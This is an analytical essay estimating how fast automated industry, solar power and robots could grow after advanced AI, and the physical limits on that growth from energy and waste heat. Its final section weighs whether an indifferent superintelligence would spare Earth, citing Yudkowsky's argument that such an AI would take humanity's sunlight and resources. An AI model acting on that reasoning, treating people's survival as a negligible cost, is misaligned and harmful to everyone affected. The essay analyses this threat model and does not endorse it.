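In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AIs tell them how to do it better, perhaps by watching through a worn camera and giving instant advice. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that better individual work could double output, better-run companies could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. They round the result to tenfold. This is probably too optimistic, because they base the tripling on the gap between average and top companies, and top companies may owe part of their lead to location, prices or brands that AI advice could not copy. Binder assumes AI could close only about a third of a similar gap between factories.

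In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. First, American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would take about two years to produce the value of their capital. Better management by AI might reduce this to a year or less. Second, a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months, but new factories and the cost of building them quickly raise the estimate to one to two years. Cheaper design and management might halve that.

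Their main text estimates that the first doubling would take about a year, but the appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". Binder's transition model supports the longer estimate for the economy as a whole, although the number of robots could double sooner because it starts so small.

The third stage is nanotechnology, with machines small enough to copy themselves very quickly. Between the second and third stages, growth would speed up as manufacturers learned to build robots more cheaply. Based on the records of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to halve after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

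Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. After five and a quarter years, the number of robots would have grown 512-fold and would be doubling every six or seven weeks. If the doubling time instead halved after every five doublings, reaching the same speed would take eight and three-quarter years.

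### What animals show about the limit

Davidson and Hadshar at Forethought use biology to estimate that the fastest possible doubling time for robots is days or weeks. Some bacteria double within hours, but they are too simple to build an industry. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days, and rats can do so in about six weeks.

Rats can copy themselves more easily than robots could because they eat food that plants and other animals have already assembled. Robots would need refined metal and chips, which somebody would have to make from rock. Plants are a better comparison. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* mentions duckweed, a small floating plant that builds itself from air, water and sunlight and can double in a day or two. The fastest algae can double in a couple of hours, but Binder points out in his fourth part that they cannot generate electricity or carry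 energy over long distances.

Living things prove that matter can copy itself this quickly, but a system able to make everything a modern economy makes may not be able to. Each cell contains all the machinery it needs to reproduce, while a robot needs parts from thousands of factories.

The learning curves are also uncertain. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the Earth could power about 10^14 humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people had built by 2025. They extend learning curves from ordinary industries across that billionfold increase. This gives a doubling time of a few hours in their middle case and less than a second in their most aggressive case. No factory could copy itself in a second, so the curves must stop applying at some unknown point.

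### Weaknesses in the calculations

Binder and Forethought both self-published their work without peer review. Binder wrote his appendices with a lot of help from AI and describes them as less polished than the main text. He revised the first part in May 2026 after recalculating the costs of robots and computers, which lowered the growth rates moderately. However, the official data and the method are well established, and other economists can repeat the calculation.

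The data could hide bottlenecks. The tables measure each industry's output in dollars, so a dollar's worth of ordinary components counts the same as a dollar's worth of the most advanced chips. If only one company makes a machine that chip factories need, the much larger industry total hides that company's limited output. In his replies, djbinder doubts that chips would hold up growth, because they are a small part of the capital required. But he has not studied this in detail and accepts that a larger industry's total could hide a bottleneck.

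Coarse data can make growth look slower as well as faster. When Binder grouped the American economy into 45 industries instead of 398, the calculated growth rate was about 11% lower. But that comparison only shows the effect of averaging, and can't reveal a single scarce product that even the detailed tables leave out.

Binder's calculation also assumes that engineers have already done the hardest work, which is developing AIs and robots that can do every job in mining, manufacturing and construction at a reasonable cost. If some of those jobs still needed people, they would become weak links, and growth could accelerate as slowly as Jones and Tonetti predict. We can't tell from Binder's figures whether that will happen.

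Binder discussed his results in Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview. A person who shared the episode on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. This is fair, because an input-output model calculates how fast machines could copy themselves if their owners wanted growth above almost everything else. It doesn't address whether governments would allow that growth or investors would pay for it.

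### How long until everyone is rich?

Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output. He also calculates that an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months. At that rate, tenfold growth would take 3.3 doublings, or about 5.5 years.

At that point, however, people would receive only half of the output. They could stop expanding and consume nearly all of it, setting aside only enough for repairs. If they kept reinvesting half, total output would have to grow 20-fold, which would take 4.3 doublings, or 7.2 years.

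An industry that doubles every 20 months while reinvesting half its output would grow at a rate of 0.83 if it reinvested everything. That is higher than the 0.59 in Binder's own model once it includes depletion and construction delays. The next table repeats the calculation for other rates. Its solar power figures use the rough estimate of 0.38 from above.

| Case | Growth rate if everything is reinvested | Doubling time if half is reinvested | Tenfold output | Twentyfold output |
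|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's August essay | 0.83 | 20 months | 5.5 years | 7.2 years |
| With depletion and delays | 0.59 | 2.3 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| Solar power with batteries and delays | 0.38 | 3.6 years | 12 years | 16 years |
| Improved methods | 1 to 2 | 8 to 17 months | 2.3 to 4.6 years | 3 to 6 years |

All these times start after the transition, once the economy has the right mix of industries. In the middle row of the transition model, the first two doublings take 4.3 and 2.3 years. If they took that long and the rest followed either of the first two rows here, output would take 10 to 12 years from full automation to grow twentyfold. Binder says "within a decade or so".

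Even the fastest of these cases is much too slow for a utopia within days or months of superintelligence. They would allow abundance about a decade after machines can do all the physical work, which would be very fast by historical standards. But the estimates are based on American factories and supply chains. Countries with little industry would have to import their first machines or wait for someone to build them there.

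### Robots in 2026

In late 2026, machines are far from able to do all the physical work. Binder reports that the best robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Language models can fly drones and give robot arms high-level instructions. He judges that current AI systems are not close to AGI, and he has tried and failed to automate his own job.

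He argues that the hardware is already good enough and that the obstacle is control. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used similar machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. A machine can therefore do skilled physical work if something intelligent directs it. These examples are weaker evidence about cost and reliability, because a surgical robot does a few hours of supervised work and has a team to maintain it. An automated factory would need machines that could work for months with only other machines to repair them.

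Price looks like less of an obstacle. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid, the G1, for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell its full-sized Optimus for $20,000. By Binder's arithmetic, even a $30,000 robot working at a quarter of human speed would pay for itself in about six months, provided it could do the job.

Robot production is still tiny. Forethought estimated that fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had ever been built as of 2025, and noted that the world's stock of robots of all kinds had taken six years to double. In Binder's transition model, there are more than 20 million robots by about the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth.

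Going from 100,000 to 20 million robots takes 7.6 doublings. To do that in four years, manufacturers would have to double the number about every six months. Binder compares his figures with research by Epoch AI, which found that the numbers of established types of robot have doubled every 10 to 16 months. At that pace, 7.6 doublings would take between six and ten years, so if AGI arrived tomorrow, a shortage of robots would probably add several years to Binder's schedule. The shortage could be much smaller if AGI arrived later, because Epoch AI also thought that factories could be making 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged.

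### What to measure

Researchers can test parts of this before AGI exists. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. That tested the method well for an economy that changed gradually. A harder test would be to apply Binder's transition model to the American economy of 1940 and compare its predictions with how quickly wartime factories expanded. Economists could also count advanced chips, precision bearings and other specialised products separately, rather than as part of larger industries.

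The most direct evidence would come from a group of factories that tried to make all of their own machines. Its owners could record how many hours of human work each new machine took, what share of its parts they had to buy elsewhere, and how long the group took to copy itself completely. In an early attempt, they would probably buy chips and motors and rely on people for repairs. If the human hours and the share of bought parts fell steadily with each copy, Binder's rates would begin to be plausible as forecasts. Cheaper AI would do little to speed up the copying if robots still needed a technician every few hours.

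## How much energy the transformation would take

Self-replicating robots would still need power, and so would the mines, smelters and factories that supplied their parts. Building power stations also takes energy. An automated industry can therefore grow no faster than its power stations can replace the energy used to build them.

### The energy in a kilogram of metal

Embodied energy is the energy it takes to make something from raw materials. No invention can reduce it below a minimum set by chemistry. Iron ore, for example, is iron combined with oxygen, and combining them releases energy. A smelter has to supply at least that much energy to separate them again. Chemists can calculate this minimum, the Gibbs free energy, from standard tables.

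In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (June 2026), Damon Binder compared these minimums with what industry uses today. The figures below are in megajoules (millions of joules) per kilogram.

| Material | Energy used today | Thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Copper | 37 | Below zero |
| Silicon power electronics | 66 | 8 |
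| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |

The minimum energy needed to extract copper from its ore is below zero, because copper's main ores contain sulphur, and oxidising the sulphur releases more energy than it takes to free the metal. Producing copper still takes a lot of energy in practice, because miners have to crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

The figures for today's energy use overstate industry's waste because they include the fuel that power stations burn, not just the electricity that reaches the smelter. The best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the minimum possible energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed that. Even a superintelligence that smelted with the minimum energy would save only about half the energy those plants use. It could save far more by designing things that need less metal.

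### Why payback time limits growth

Energy payback time is how long an energy source must run to yield the energy that went into building it. Suppose a solar installation takes 600 megajoules to build and delivers 20 megajoules a day. It pays back in 30 days. If all its output goes into building more installations, capacity grows by at most a thirtieth a day, and the shortest possible doubling time is

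ln 2 × 30 days = 21 days

Free labour and free machines would not shorten the doubling time. If half the power went to homes and other factories, it would be 42 days.

Binder calculates that in an economy running on electricity, today's solar technology would take about 1.6 years to replace what went into building it, so solar capacity could not double in less than 13 months. The other industries he lists are much faster. Machine-tool makers take 29 days, for example, and steel mills take about 19. Adding up the energy in a modern solar farm's materials gives a shorter time of about a year, which would still be the slowest on the list.

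Fossil-fuel power produces as much energy as was used to set it up in about a month, which is why Binder's fossil-fuelled economy grows faster than his solar one. Even if energy were free, the fossil-fuelled economy would grow only moderately faster. In one version of his model, the shortest doubling time falls only from about seven months to five and a half, because steel and machine tools then become the constraint.

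### A power system made of plastic film

Most of the mass in an ordinary solar farm helps it survive 25 years of weather, but a fast-growing economy gains little from equipment that lasts so long. Binder therefore designed a system to last one year and use as little material as possible.

The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that each layer can be half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A machine would unroll the film across the ground and staple it down.

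Each square metre takes about 4.1 megajoules to make. A sunny site receives an average of about 200 watts per square metre over day and night, of which the film would deliver 40. It would pay back its own energy in

4.1 million joules / 40 watts ≈ 102,000 seconds

or about 28 hours. But a factory also needs wires to bring the power in and batteries to keep it running at night, and these take more energy to make than the film does.

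| Distance from panels to users | Payback without storage | Payback with storage | With storage, if all materials took the minimum energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the panels | 1.7 days | 4.3 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days | 1.4 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43 days | 28 days | 10 days |

Batteries lengthen the payback time over short transmission distances but shorten it over long ones. Without batteries, the lines have to carry the whole midday peak and then carry nothing at night, so they need about two and a half times as much metal to deliver the same average power.

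In Binder's main example, solar panels with storage and 1,000 km of transmission take about 10 days to generate the energy used to build the whole system. Nearly two-thirds of that energy goes into wires, pylons and converters. An AI planning for speed would probably put its factories in the desert beside the panels, which would cut the time by more than half.

Nearly all of the reduction from over a year to 10 days comes from using less material, since the calculation assumes that making each kilogram takes as much energy as it does today. Perfectly efficient manufacturing would shorten the time only about threefold more.

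### Adding the factories

The calculation so far leaves out the energy needed to build smelters, cable plants and trucks. This hardly matters when growth is slow, because a smelter produces metal for decades. But in a fast-growing economy most smelters are new, so the energy used to build them is spread over much less metal.

An aluminium smelting cell built to last a year contains about 2.6 terajoules (trillion joules) of embodied energy. Making the aluminium it produces in its first 16 days takes the same amount of energy. If a cell is much younger than that, building it has taken more energy than making its metal.

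Binder estimated this figure for 36 processes. If r is the growth rate per day, the average age of the equipment is 1/r days, and the payback time for the whole system, including its factories, becomes

10.4 + 154r days

The first number is the payback time with free factories, and the second measures how much energy is tied up in them. Growth at the limit means that r multiplied by the payback time equals 1, so

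154r² + 10.4r = 1

The positive solution is r = 0.0536, or about 5.4% a day, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. At that rate the factories add about eight days to the payback time.

Delays add a few more days, raising the doubling time to about 16 days. Copper takes about a week to refine, and solar panels finished at sunset produce no power until morning. Some smelters and kilns would take up to five weeks to build, partly because their linings crack if they heat up too quickly.

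That assumes the mines, factories and panels are all in one place. When Binder added up to 12 days of transport and waiting at every link in the supply chain, the shortest doubling time across his four main designs stayed between about ten days and a month. He also repeated the calculation with as much equipment as today's factories use, which gave a doubling time of 32 days.

### Which parts are unproven

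Nobody sells panels like these at scale. Cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, and Binder assumes 25% for a whole panel. The film would also have to survive a year outdoors. Moisture damages perovskites, so the design includes thin aluminium oxide barriers, which account for more than a quarter of the film's embodied energy.

How long the panels last would matter less while the system was growing than after growth stopped. With a doubling time of 16 days, the system would double more than five times in three months, so only about 2% of all the panels ever built would be older than that. Once growth stopped, replacing the panels and the rest of the system every year would take about 3% of the power the panels produced, and replacing everything every three months would take about 12%, not counting the factories.

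The battery has a similar problem. It stores energy by turning iron ore into iron and releases it by letting the iron rust. A catalyst of iron, nitrogen and carbon speeds up the reaction with oxygen, but researchers have shown that it works only for hundreds of hours, and a year has 8,760. Binder's fallback is a simpler catalyst, which would lower the share of stored energy that the battery returns from 55% to about 50%. A failed catalyst would therefore matter much less than a film that failed within weeks, which would ruin the whole design.

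Known reserves of caesium and iodine, which the perovskite needs, would run out before the system reached 100 TW. But seawater contains plenty of iodine, and Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible. The panels for 18 TW would contain about a million tonnes of lead, so somebody would have to collect the old film every year.

He developed the design with help from Claude, which also estimated the weights of the factories, and he warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously. An error of a factor of two or three in either direction would not change the main result that a power supply could in principle double in weeks. But Binder expects the whole economy to double only about once a year with present methods, and robots and chips have much longer supply chains than plastic film.

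### How much energy abundance would need

Americans use about 9 kilowatts of primary energy each. Supplying eight billion people at that rate would take 72 terawatts (TW), or 3.6 times the present world supply of about 20 TW. At today's efficiency, only about 40% of the 72 TW would do useful work, so about 30 TW of electricity could provide the same standard of living.

A post-work society would also need power for its machines. In the next table, each person has one robot that draws a kilowatt continuously, a generous allowance for a human-sized machine, and one AI chip of about 700 watts to control it.

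| Use, for eight billion people | Electricity needed | Compared with present generation (3.5 TW) |
|---|---|---|
| American living standards, mostly electric | 30 TW | 9 times |
| One 1 kW robot each | 8 TW | 2.3 times |
| One 700-watt AI chip each | 5.6 TW | 1.6 times |
| Total | about 44 TW | 12 times |

Making the robots would take less energy than running them. If each weighed 60 kilograms and took 200 megajoules per kilogram to make, eight billion of them would need 96 exajoules, about 15% of what the world uses in a year. If each then drew a kilowatt, together they would use another 96 exajoules in less than five months.

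The total of 44 TW is about 140 times what solar power now generates, or roughly seven doublings. If solar power kept doubling every three years, it would reach that level in 21 years without help from superintelligence. Binder's minimal system could in principle reach it in under four months once somebody had built its first factories. Energy for abundance therefore looks achievable either way, though it is unclear whether it would take months or decades.

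These estimates might be too low. Binder thinks universal wealth would require physical output to rise more than tenfold. Without gains in efficiency, that would take over 200 TW of primary energy.

### When heat becomes the limit

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever they use it for. A car's motion warms the air, the brakes and the road, and a computer gives off practically all its electricity as heat. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more.

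The present amount is small. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, 20 TW comes to

20 × 10^12 / 5.1 × 10^14 ≈ 0.04 watts per square metre

*Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* uses a slightly higher figure of 23 TW, compared with about 120,000 TW of sunlight. But the heat is concentrated in cities, and the paper cites forecasts that it could warm whole continents by 0.4–0.9 °C by 2100.

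A hundredfold rise in energy use would add about 4 watts of heat per square metre. That is roughly the extra heating from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which climate scientists expect to warm the planet by about 3 °C in the long run. At the 1.7% growth of 2025, the rise would take about 270 years, but if energy use doubled yearly along with the economy, it would take less than seven, since a hundredfold rise is 6.6 doublings.

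Providing abundance would not bring the world near this limit. Nuclear power stations release about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, so generating all 44 TW from them would release 132 TW of heat. That would add about 0.26 watts per square metre, or 7% of the heating from doubled carbon dioxide. Heat would become a problem if the economy kept growing for years after everyone had enough.

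*Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) quotes an earlier warning of this kind from the climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who calculated in the 1960s that heat from human energy use would rival the heat from the Sun in less than 200 years if energy use kept growing at the same rate. His calculation was correct, but growth has slowed a great deal since then.

UC San Diego's *The Outer Limits* summarises a longer projection by the physicist Tom Murphy. He starts from 18 TW and assumes that energy use keeps growing tenfold each century, or about 2.3% a year. In about 400 years people would be using more energy than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and soon afterwards the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water. After 1,300 years they would need the entire output of the Sun. Murphy uses the projection to show that such growth has to stop, and says it is not a prediction.

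If energy use doubled every year, it would rise tenfold in 3.3 years instead of the century in Murphy's schedule. In less than 14 years, it would reach a level that would eventually boil the oceans, though they would take time to warm.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) calls this boiling point the "Kelvin Limit" and argues that efficiency cannot get around it. The limit does apply to the energy people use, but efficiency can still increase what they get from each joule. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, combined simple economic and physical models and found that, depending on the assumptions, waste heat either never limits economic growth or does so within a few hundred years. Their work concerns economies that grow by a few per cent a year at most, so it offers little reassurance about one that doubles yearly.

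### Why solar power adds less heat

*Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) concludes that solar, wind and wave power would let people use far more energy without heating the planet further. Burning coal or splitting uranium adds heat from energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Most of the sunlight that hits a solar panel would have warmed the ground anyway. The panel turns some of it into electricity, which becomes heat later and somewhere else.

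This understates the heat from solar power, because panels are often darker than the surfaces they cover. Suppose a desert receives 200 watts per square metre and reflects 35% of it, so the sand absorbs 130 watts. A panel that reflects 10% absorbs 180. It delivers 40 watts of electricity and adds 50 watts of heat to the planet. Each watt of electricity therefore adds about 1.25 watts of heat, compared with about 3 for nuclear power. Over dark sea water, which reflects less than the panel, the extra heat would be close to zero. Engineers could also offset some of the heating by making other surfaces more reflective.

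Solar power would eventually run out of space instead. At 40 watts per square metre, 20 TW would need about 500,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Spain, plus up to half as much again to offset storage and transmission losses. Generating a hundred times as much power would take at least a third of the world's land. If Binder's system started from today's solar output and doubled every 16 days, it would cover all the world's land within about seven and a half months. It would have to stop sooner if people wanted to keep their farms and forests, and floating panels on the sea would allow only a few more doublings.

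Carl Shulman's million watts per person comes to 8,000 TW for the whole world. Producing this much energy from fusion would heat the Earth by about 16 watts per square metre, four times the heating from doubled carbon dioxide. Solar power would heat the planet less, but at 40 watts per square metre it would need more land than the Earth has. Far more energy is available in space, where a Dyson swarm (a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun) could gather it without heating the Earth.

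### Fast replicators would run hot

Molecular machines could perhaps copy themselves much faster than factories, but they too would give off heat. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, proposed an upper limit of about 1,000 TW for all human activity on Earth, which he called a fairly liberal estimate. For ten billion people, this would be 100 kilowatts each, about 11 times what an American uses now. The heat released would add about 2 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, about half the heating from doubled carbon dioxide.

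A year later, Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, applied the same reasoning to a disaster often called "grey goo", in which tiny machines turn all living matter into copies of themselves. If heat were no obstacle and each machine copied itself every 100 seconds, this would take about two hours.

Freitas then assumed that building a kilogram of machines released 100 megajoules of heat, not much more than the energy now used to make a kilogram of aluminium. Toward the end, the machines would have to slow down or overheat their surroundings. If they limited global warming to about 4 °C, they would take about 20 months to consume all life. If they let the surface reach the boiling point of water, their last doubling would shorten to about 12 days. Freitas argued that faster machines would be easier to detect because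 they would run hotter.

His temperatures are rough, because they leave out greenhouse gases. In his calculation, about 10,000 TW of heat, or 20 watts per square metre, warms the planet by 4 °C. By the usual estimate of how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, that much heating would eventually warm it by about 15 °C, although the oceans would delay this. To keep long-run warming within 4 °C, the machines would need about six years.

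The limit also depends on the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Freitas reports Eric Drexler's estimate that nearly reversible processes might release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. The same destruction would then take hours, but nobody has a design that would achieve this.

The heat limit would barely constrain peaceful nanofactories. If they made a tonne of goods a year for each of eight billion people, at the same 100 megajoules per kilogram, they would release about 25 TW of heat, a little more than the world's energy use does today.

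### Power shortages in 2025 and 2026

The electricity industry now expands much more slowly than a quick transformation would require. Suppliers have struggled to keep up even with demand from data centres. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 in 2030. The 2024 figure is an average of 47 gigawatts, less than 1% of what eight billion robots would need.

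Casey Handmer discussed the reasons with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *China is killing the US on energy*. Handmer runs Terraform Industries, which aims to make fuel from solar electricity, so he has a stake in solar power. He said in 2025 that customers had already reserved nearly all the gas turbines manufacturers could make before about 2030, and that expanding production was expensive. Transformers and grid capacity were also running short. Buyers of large transformers often wait two years or more.

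New power stations also have to wait for a connection to the grid. At the end of 2024, projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts were in the queue to join American grids, more than the combined capacity of every power station running in the country. Many of these projects will never be built, and the rest typically take around five years from application to operation.

Handmer expects large data centres to avoid the wait by building their own power stations, as some aluminium plants once did. Patel objected that the companies spending the money had chosen gas, not solar. Handmer replied that gas works for the first few sites but that turbines can't keep up with demand of tens of gigawatts a year. Handmer may be right, but the companies' choices so far support Patel.

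Handmer estimated that electricity makes up only about a tenth of the cost of running an AI model for its customers, so AI companies can pay far more for power than households can. He pointed to a recent auction on PJM, the largest American grid, that led to very high prices for consumers. If this continued, AI's first effect on energy for many people would be higher bills.

Solar power is growing fastest. The world now installs around 600 gigawatts of panels a year, which deliver about 85 gigawatts on average because the Sun doesn't always shine. If the world kept adding 85 gigawatts of average output a year, reaching 44 terawatts would take about 500 years, so the timescale depends on whether installation keeps accelerating.

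Solar power is growing more slowly today than its energy payback time would allow. With a payback time of about a year, it could double in about eight months if all its output went into making more panels, but it actually doubles every three years. Investors wait several times longer to recover their money than the panels take to return their energy, because most of the cost is labour and equipment. Cheap robots could reduce that cost, but new power lines would still need approval.

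### Tests that researchers could run now

The cheapest useful test is to put perovskite film outdoors. Researchers could install a few thousand square metres in several climates, measure its output for a year and compare that with the energy used to make the film. They could run the iron battery for the same 8,760 hours. If both lasted, recovering the energy used in manufacture within days would become an engineering target. If the film had to be ten times heavier to survive, Binder's panel would take about 12 days to generate the energy used to make it, instead of just over one, and the system's doubling time would grow from weeks to perhaps a month or two.

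A harder test is a small solar factory that runs entirely on panels it has made. Its owners could publish how much energy they used, including the energy used to make the parts they bought, and how long the factory took to make enough panels to power a second factory. Comparing that time with the calculated energy payback time would show how much of the delay comes from physics and how much from suppliers, transport and repairs.

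Climate scientists could use existing models to simulate 100, 1,000 and 5,000 TW of solar power in deserts and on the oceans, and compare the warming with that from fusion. The results would give a better estimate of the limit to growth on Earth than Freitas's round number.

Until somebody builds such a factory, the most informative statistics are solar power's doubling time and the wait for a grid connection. If AI shortened both while people still did most of the physical work, a fast expansion after full automation would look more likely. If panels kept getting cheaper but the wait stayed at five years, the energy would be available in principle long before most people could use it.

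## What providing for people would cost a superintelligence

A superintelligence that collected most of the Sun's output could keep everyone on Earth in comfort with far less than a billionth of it. Some people conclude that even an AI with very little interest in human welfare would give up so small a share. This conclusion depends on the AI having at least some such interest, and on timing, because providing for people would take a much larger share of its resources in its first years than later on.

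### Three prices

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts in all directions. Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and orbits 150 billion metres away, so it catches a share of

πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10^6)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10^11)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

or a little under half a billionth. Leaving Earth all its sunlight would preserve its farms, forests and weather. Supplying only what people use would cost much less.

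| What the AI provides | Power | Share of the Sun's output | Solar output used each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight for the whole Earth | 170,000 TW | 4.5 × 10^−10 | 14 milliseconds' worth |
| Energy at the American level for eight billion people | 72 TW | 2 × 10^−13 | 6 microseconds' worth |
| Food energy for eight billion people | 0.8 TW | 2 × 10^−15 | 0.07 microseconds' worth |

The last row is based on Yudkowsky's figure of 100 watts for a human body and the assumption that machines could make food with almost no waste. Crops store at most about 1% of the sunlight they receive, so growing the same food in fields would take at least 80 TW of sunlight, about as much power as in the second row.

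First, a Dyson swarm inside Earth's orbit would block the planet's sunlight. Heat from the swarm might give Earth about as much energy as it receives now, but as infrared radiation that plants cannot use. The AI would have to keep a gap in the swarm that moved with Earth, or light the planet some other way.

### A billionaire asked for $77

In his 2024 essay, Yudkowsky disputes the view that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth because the solar system is so large. He compares the AI with Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, whose wealth he puts at $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, which is a little under half a billionth of that, but being rich wouldn't by itself lead him to do so.

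Selling Arnault something might not help either. He might get $77 of pleasure from a biscuit, but he won't buy yours for $77 if he can get one for less elsewhere. Likewise, people could buy their sunlight from a superintelligence only if they could use it to produce more of what the AI values than the AI could. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee this, because the AI can take the sunlight instead of trading for it.

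The argument refutes one inference, that the AI will leave Earth alone because Earth is a tiny part of what it could have. An agent that gives human life no weight will close the gap in its swarm that lets sunlight reach Earth, because doing so leaves it slightly better off. Yudkowsky adds that if the AI did care, the size of Earth's share would hardly matter, since a small fraction of the sunlight falling on Earth could keep everyone alive.

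Yudkowsky acknowledges that the argument does not show that a superintelligence would give human life no weight, and he defends that claim separately. Several readers thought Arnault was a poor example because he does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, which is more than a million times the amount that corresponds to Earth's share of the Sun's light. Another pointed out that people would be asking to keep something they already have, which is a more sympathetic request than asking a stranger for cash.

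Yudkowsky answers that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen. If Arnault handed out $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, far fewer than the number of things he could spend it on. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would choose to spend resources on human survival.

### Why the price is higher at the start

No AI would begin with a Dyson swarm. It would begin on Earth, where people already use the nearest energy and materials.

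| Power the AI controls | Share needed for American energy use worldwide |
|---|---|
| 100 TW | 72% |
| 1,000 TW | 7% |
| 170,000 TW, all the sunlight that reaches Earth | 0.04% |
| The Sun's whole output | 2 × 10^−13 |

The living world is also worth more to an AI that has few other resources. By Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figures, all the living matter on land holds about as much energy as humanity now uses in 24 years. A completed Dyson swarm would collect that much in about 40 microseconds.

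In a 2023 interview, *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky says one reason an indifferent AI would not simply fly away is that it could start colonising the universe slightly earlier by first using up the easily reached energy on Earth's surface. The main disadvantage to the AI of sparing Earth would therefore be a slight delay.

### How fast a Dyson swarm could grow

To put a number on that time, we need to know how quickly an AI could expand once it reached space. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate how long it would take automated machines to dismantle Mercury and turn it into solar collectors. They assume that:

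- the machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury
- a third of the sunlight that hits a collector becomes useful power
- a tenth of that power goes into throwing material off the planet, at nine megajoules per kilogram
- half of the material is suitable for collectors
- processing the material and putting a collector in orbit takes five years

Each new collector supplies power to launch more material. Mercury is gone after 31 years, and most of its mass leaves in the last four.

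This takes decades because processing the material takes five years, not because of the energy required. A square metre of collector weighs about four kilograms and, on these assumptions, would need less than three days to collect the energy used to launch and process its material. With those three days and the five-year delay, Binder's formula for construction delays gives a doubling time of about eight months. If processing took six months, capacity would double about every six weeks and the whole job would take five or six years.

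The six hours in the title refer to a later step, launching probes to other galaxies. In the most energy-intensive case for which Armstrong and Sandberg use that phrase, the machines launch two fusion-powered probes at 80% of the speed of light towards each of about 760 million galaxies, which takes as much energy as the finished swarm would collect in six hours. Each probe carries a machine of only 30 grams that can copy itself on arrival, and nobody knows how to make one. With a 500-tonne machine instead, the launch would take 11,400 years of the swarm's output.

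Other estimates have the swarm being built far more slowly. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* projects that satellites based around Mars would supply 18.35 TW, the world's power consumption in 2019, within fifty years. That would meet less than a third of the demand in the middle row of the table of three prices. Almost all of the difference between the estimates comes from how fast the machines can copy themselves.

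Armstrong and Sandberg's design also suggests that an AI could spare Earth while giving up little. The first square kilometre of panels on Mercury would deliver about three gigawatts, as much as three large nuclear reactors. An AI that could land those panels and the accompanying machines could do the rest of its growing away from Earth.

A superintelligence might still prefer to grow on Earth first and leave with more power. Suppose it stopped at 1,000 TW, Freitas's limit for the heat from human activity, instead of continuing to 100,000 TW and making the planet uninhabitable. It would start in space with a hundredth of the power and need 6.6 doublings to catch up. That would take 4.4 years if each doubling took eight months, or three and a half months if each took 16 days. These are upper limits on the delay, because the extra growth on Earth would also have taken time.

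### What a year's delay costs

An AI that wanted only the Sun's energy would lose very little by waiting. The Sun should shine for about another five billion years, so a year of its output is about 2 × 10^−10 of what remains. Letting Earth keep its sunlight for that whole period would give up as much energy as waiting a little over two years.

An AI that wanted to colonise the universe would lose something else, because the expansion of space keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the loss at "about one part in five billion" each year. We can check this against Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, which calculates that a signal sent today could eventually reach places that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. A signal sent a year later would reach about one light year less far, in today's distances. Volume depends on the cube of the radius,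 so the yearly loss is

3 / (16.5 × 10^9) ≈ 1.8 × 10^−10

or one part in 5.5 billion. These figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on this, and the limits would change if the model were wrong.

The fraction happens to be almost the same as for the Sun alone, but the total is vastly larger. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about four billion galaxies, so a year's delay would put roughly one galaxy out of reach. If each galaxy has as many stars as the Milky Way, a second's delay would lose several thousand stars.

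| What the AI wants | Cost of one year's delay | Cost of leaving Earth its sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's remaining output | one part in five billion | one part in two billion |
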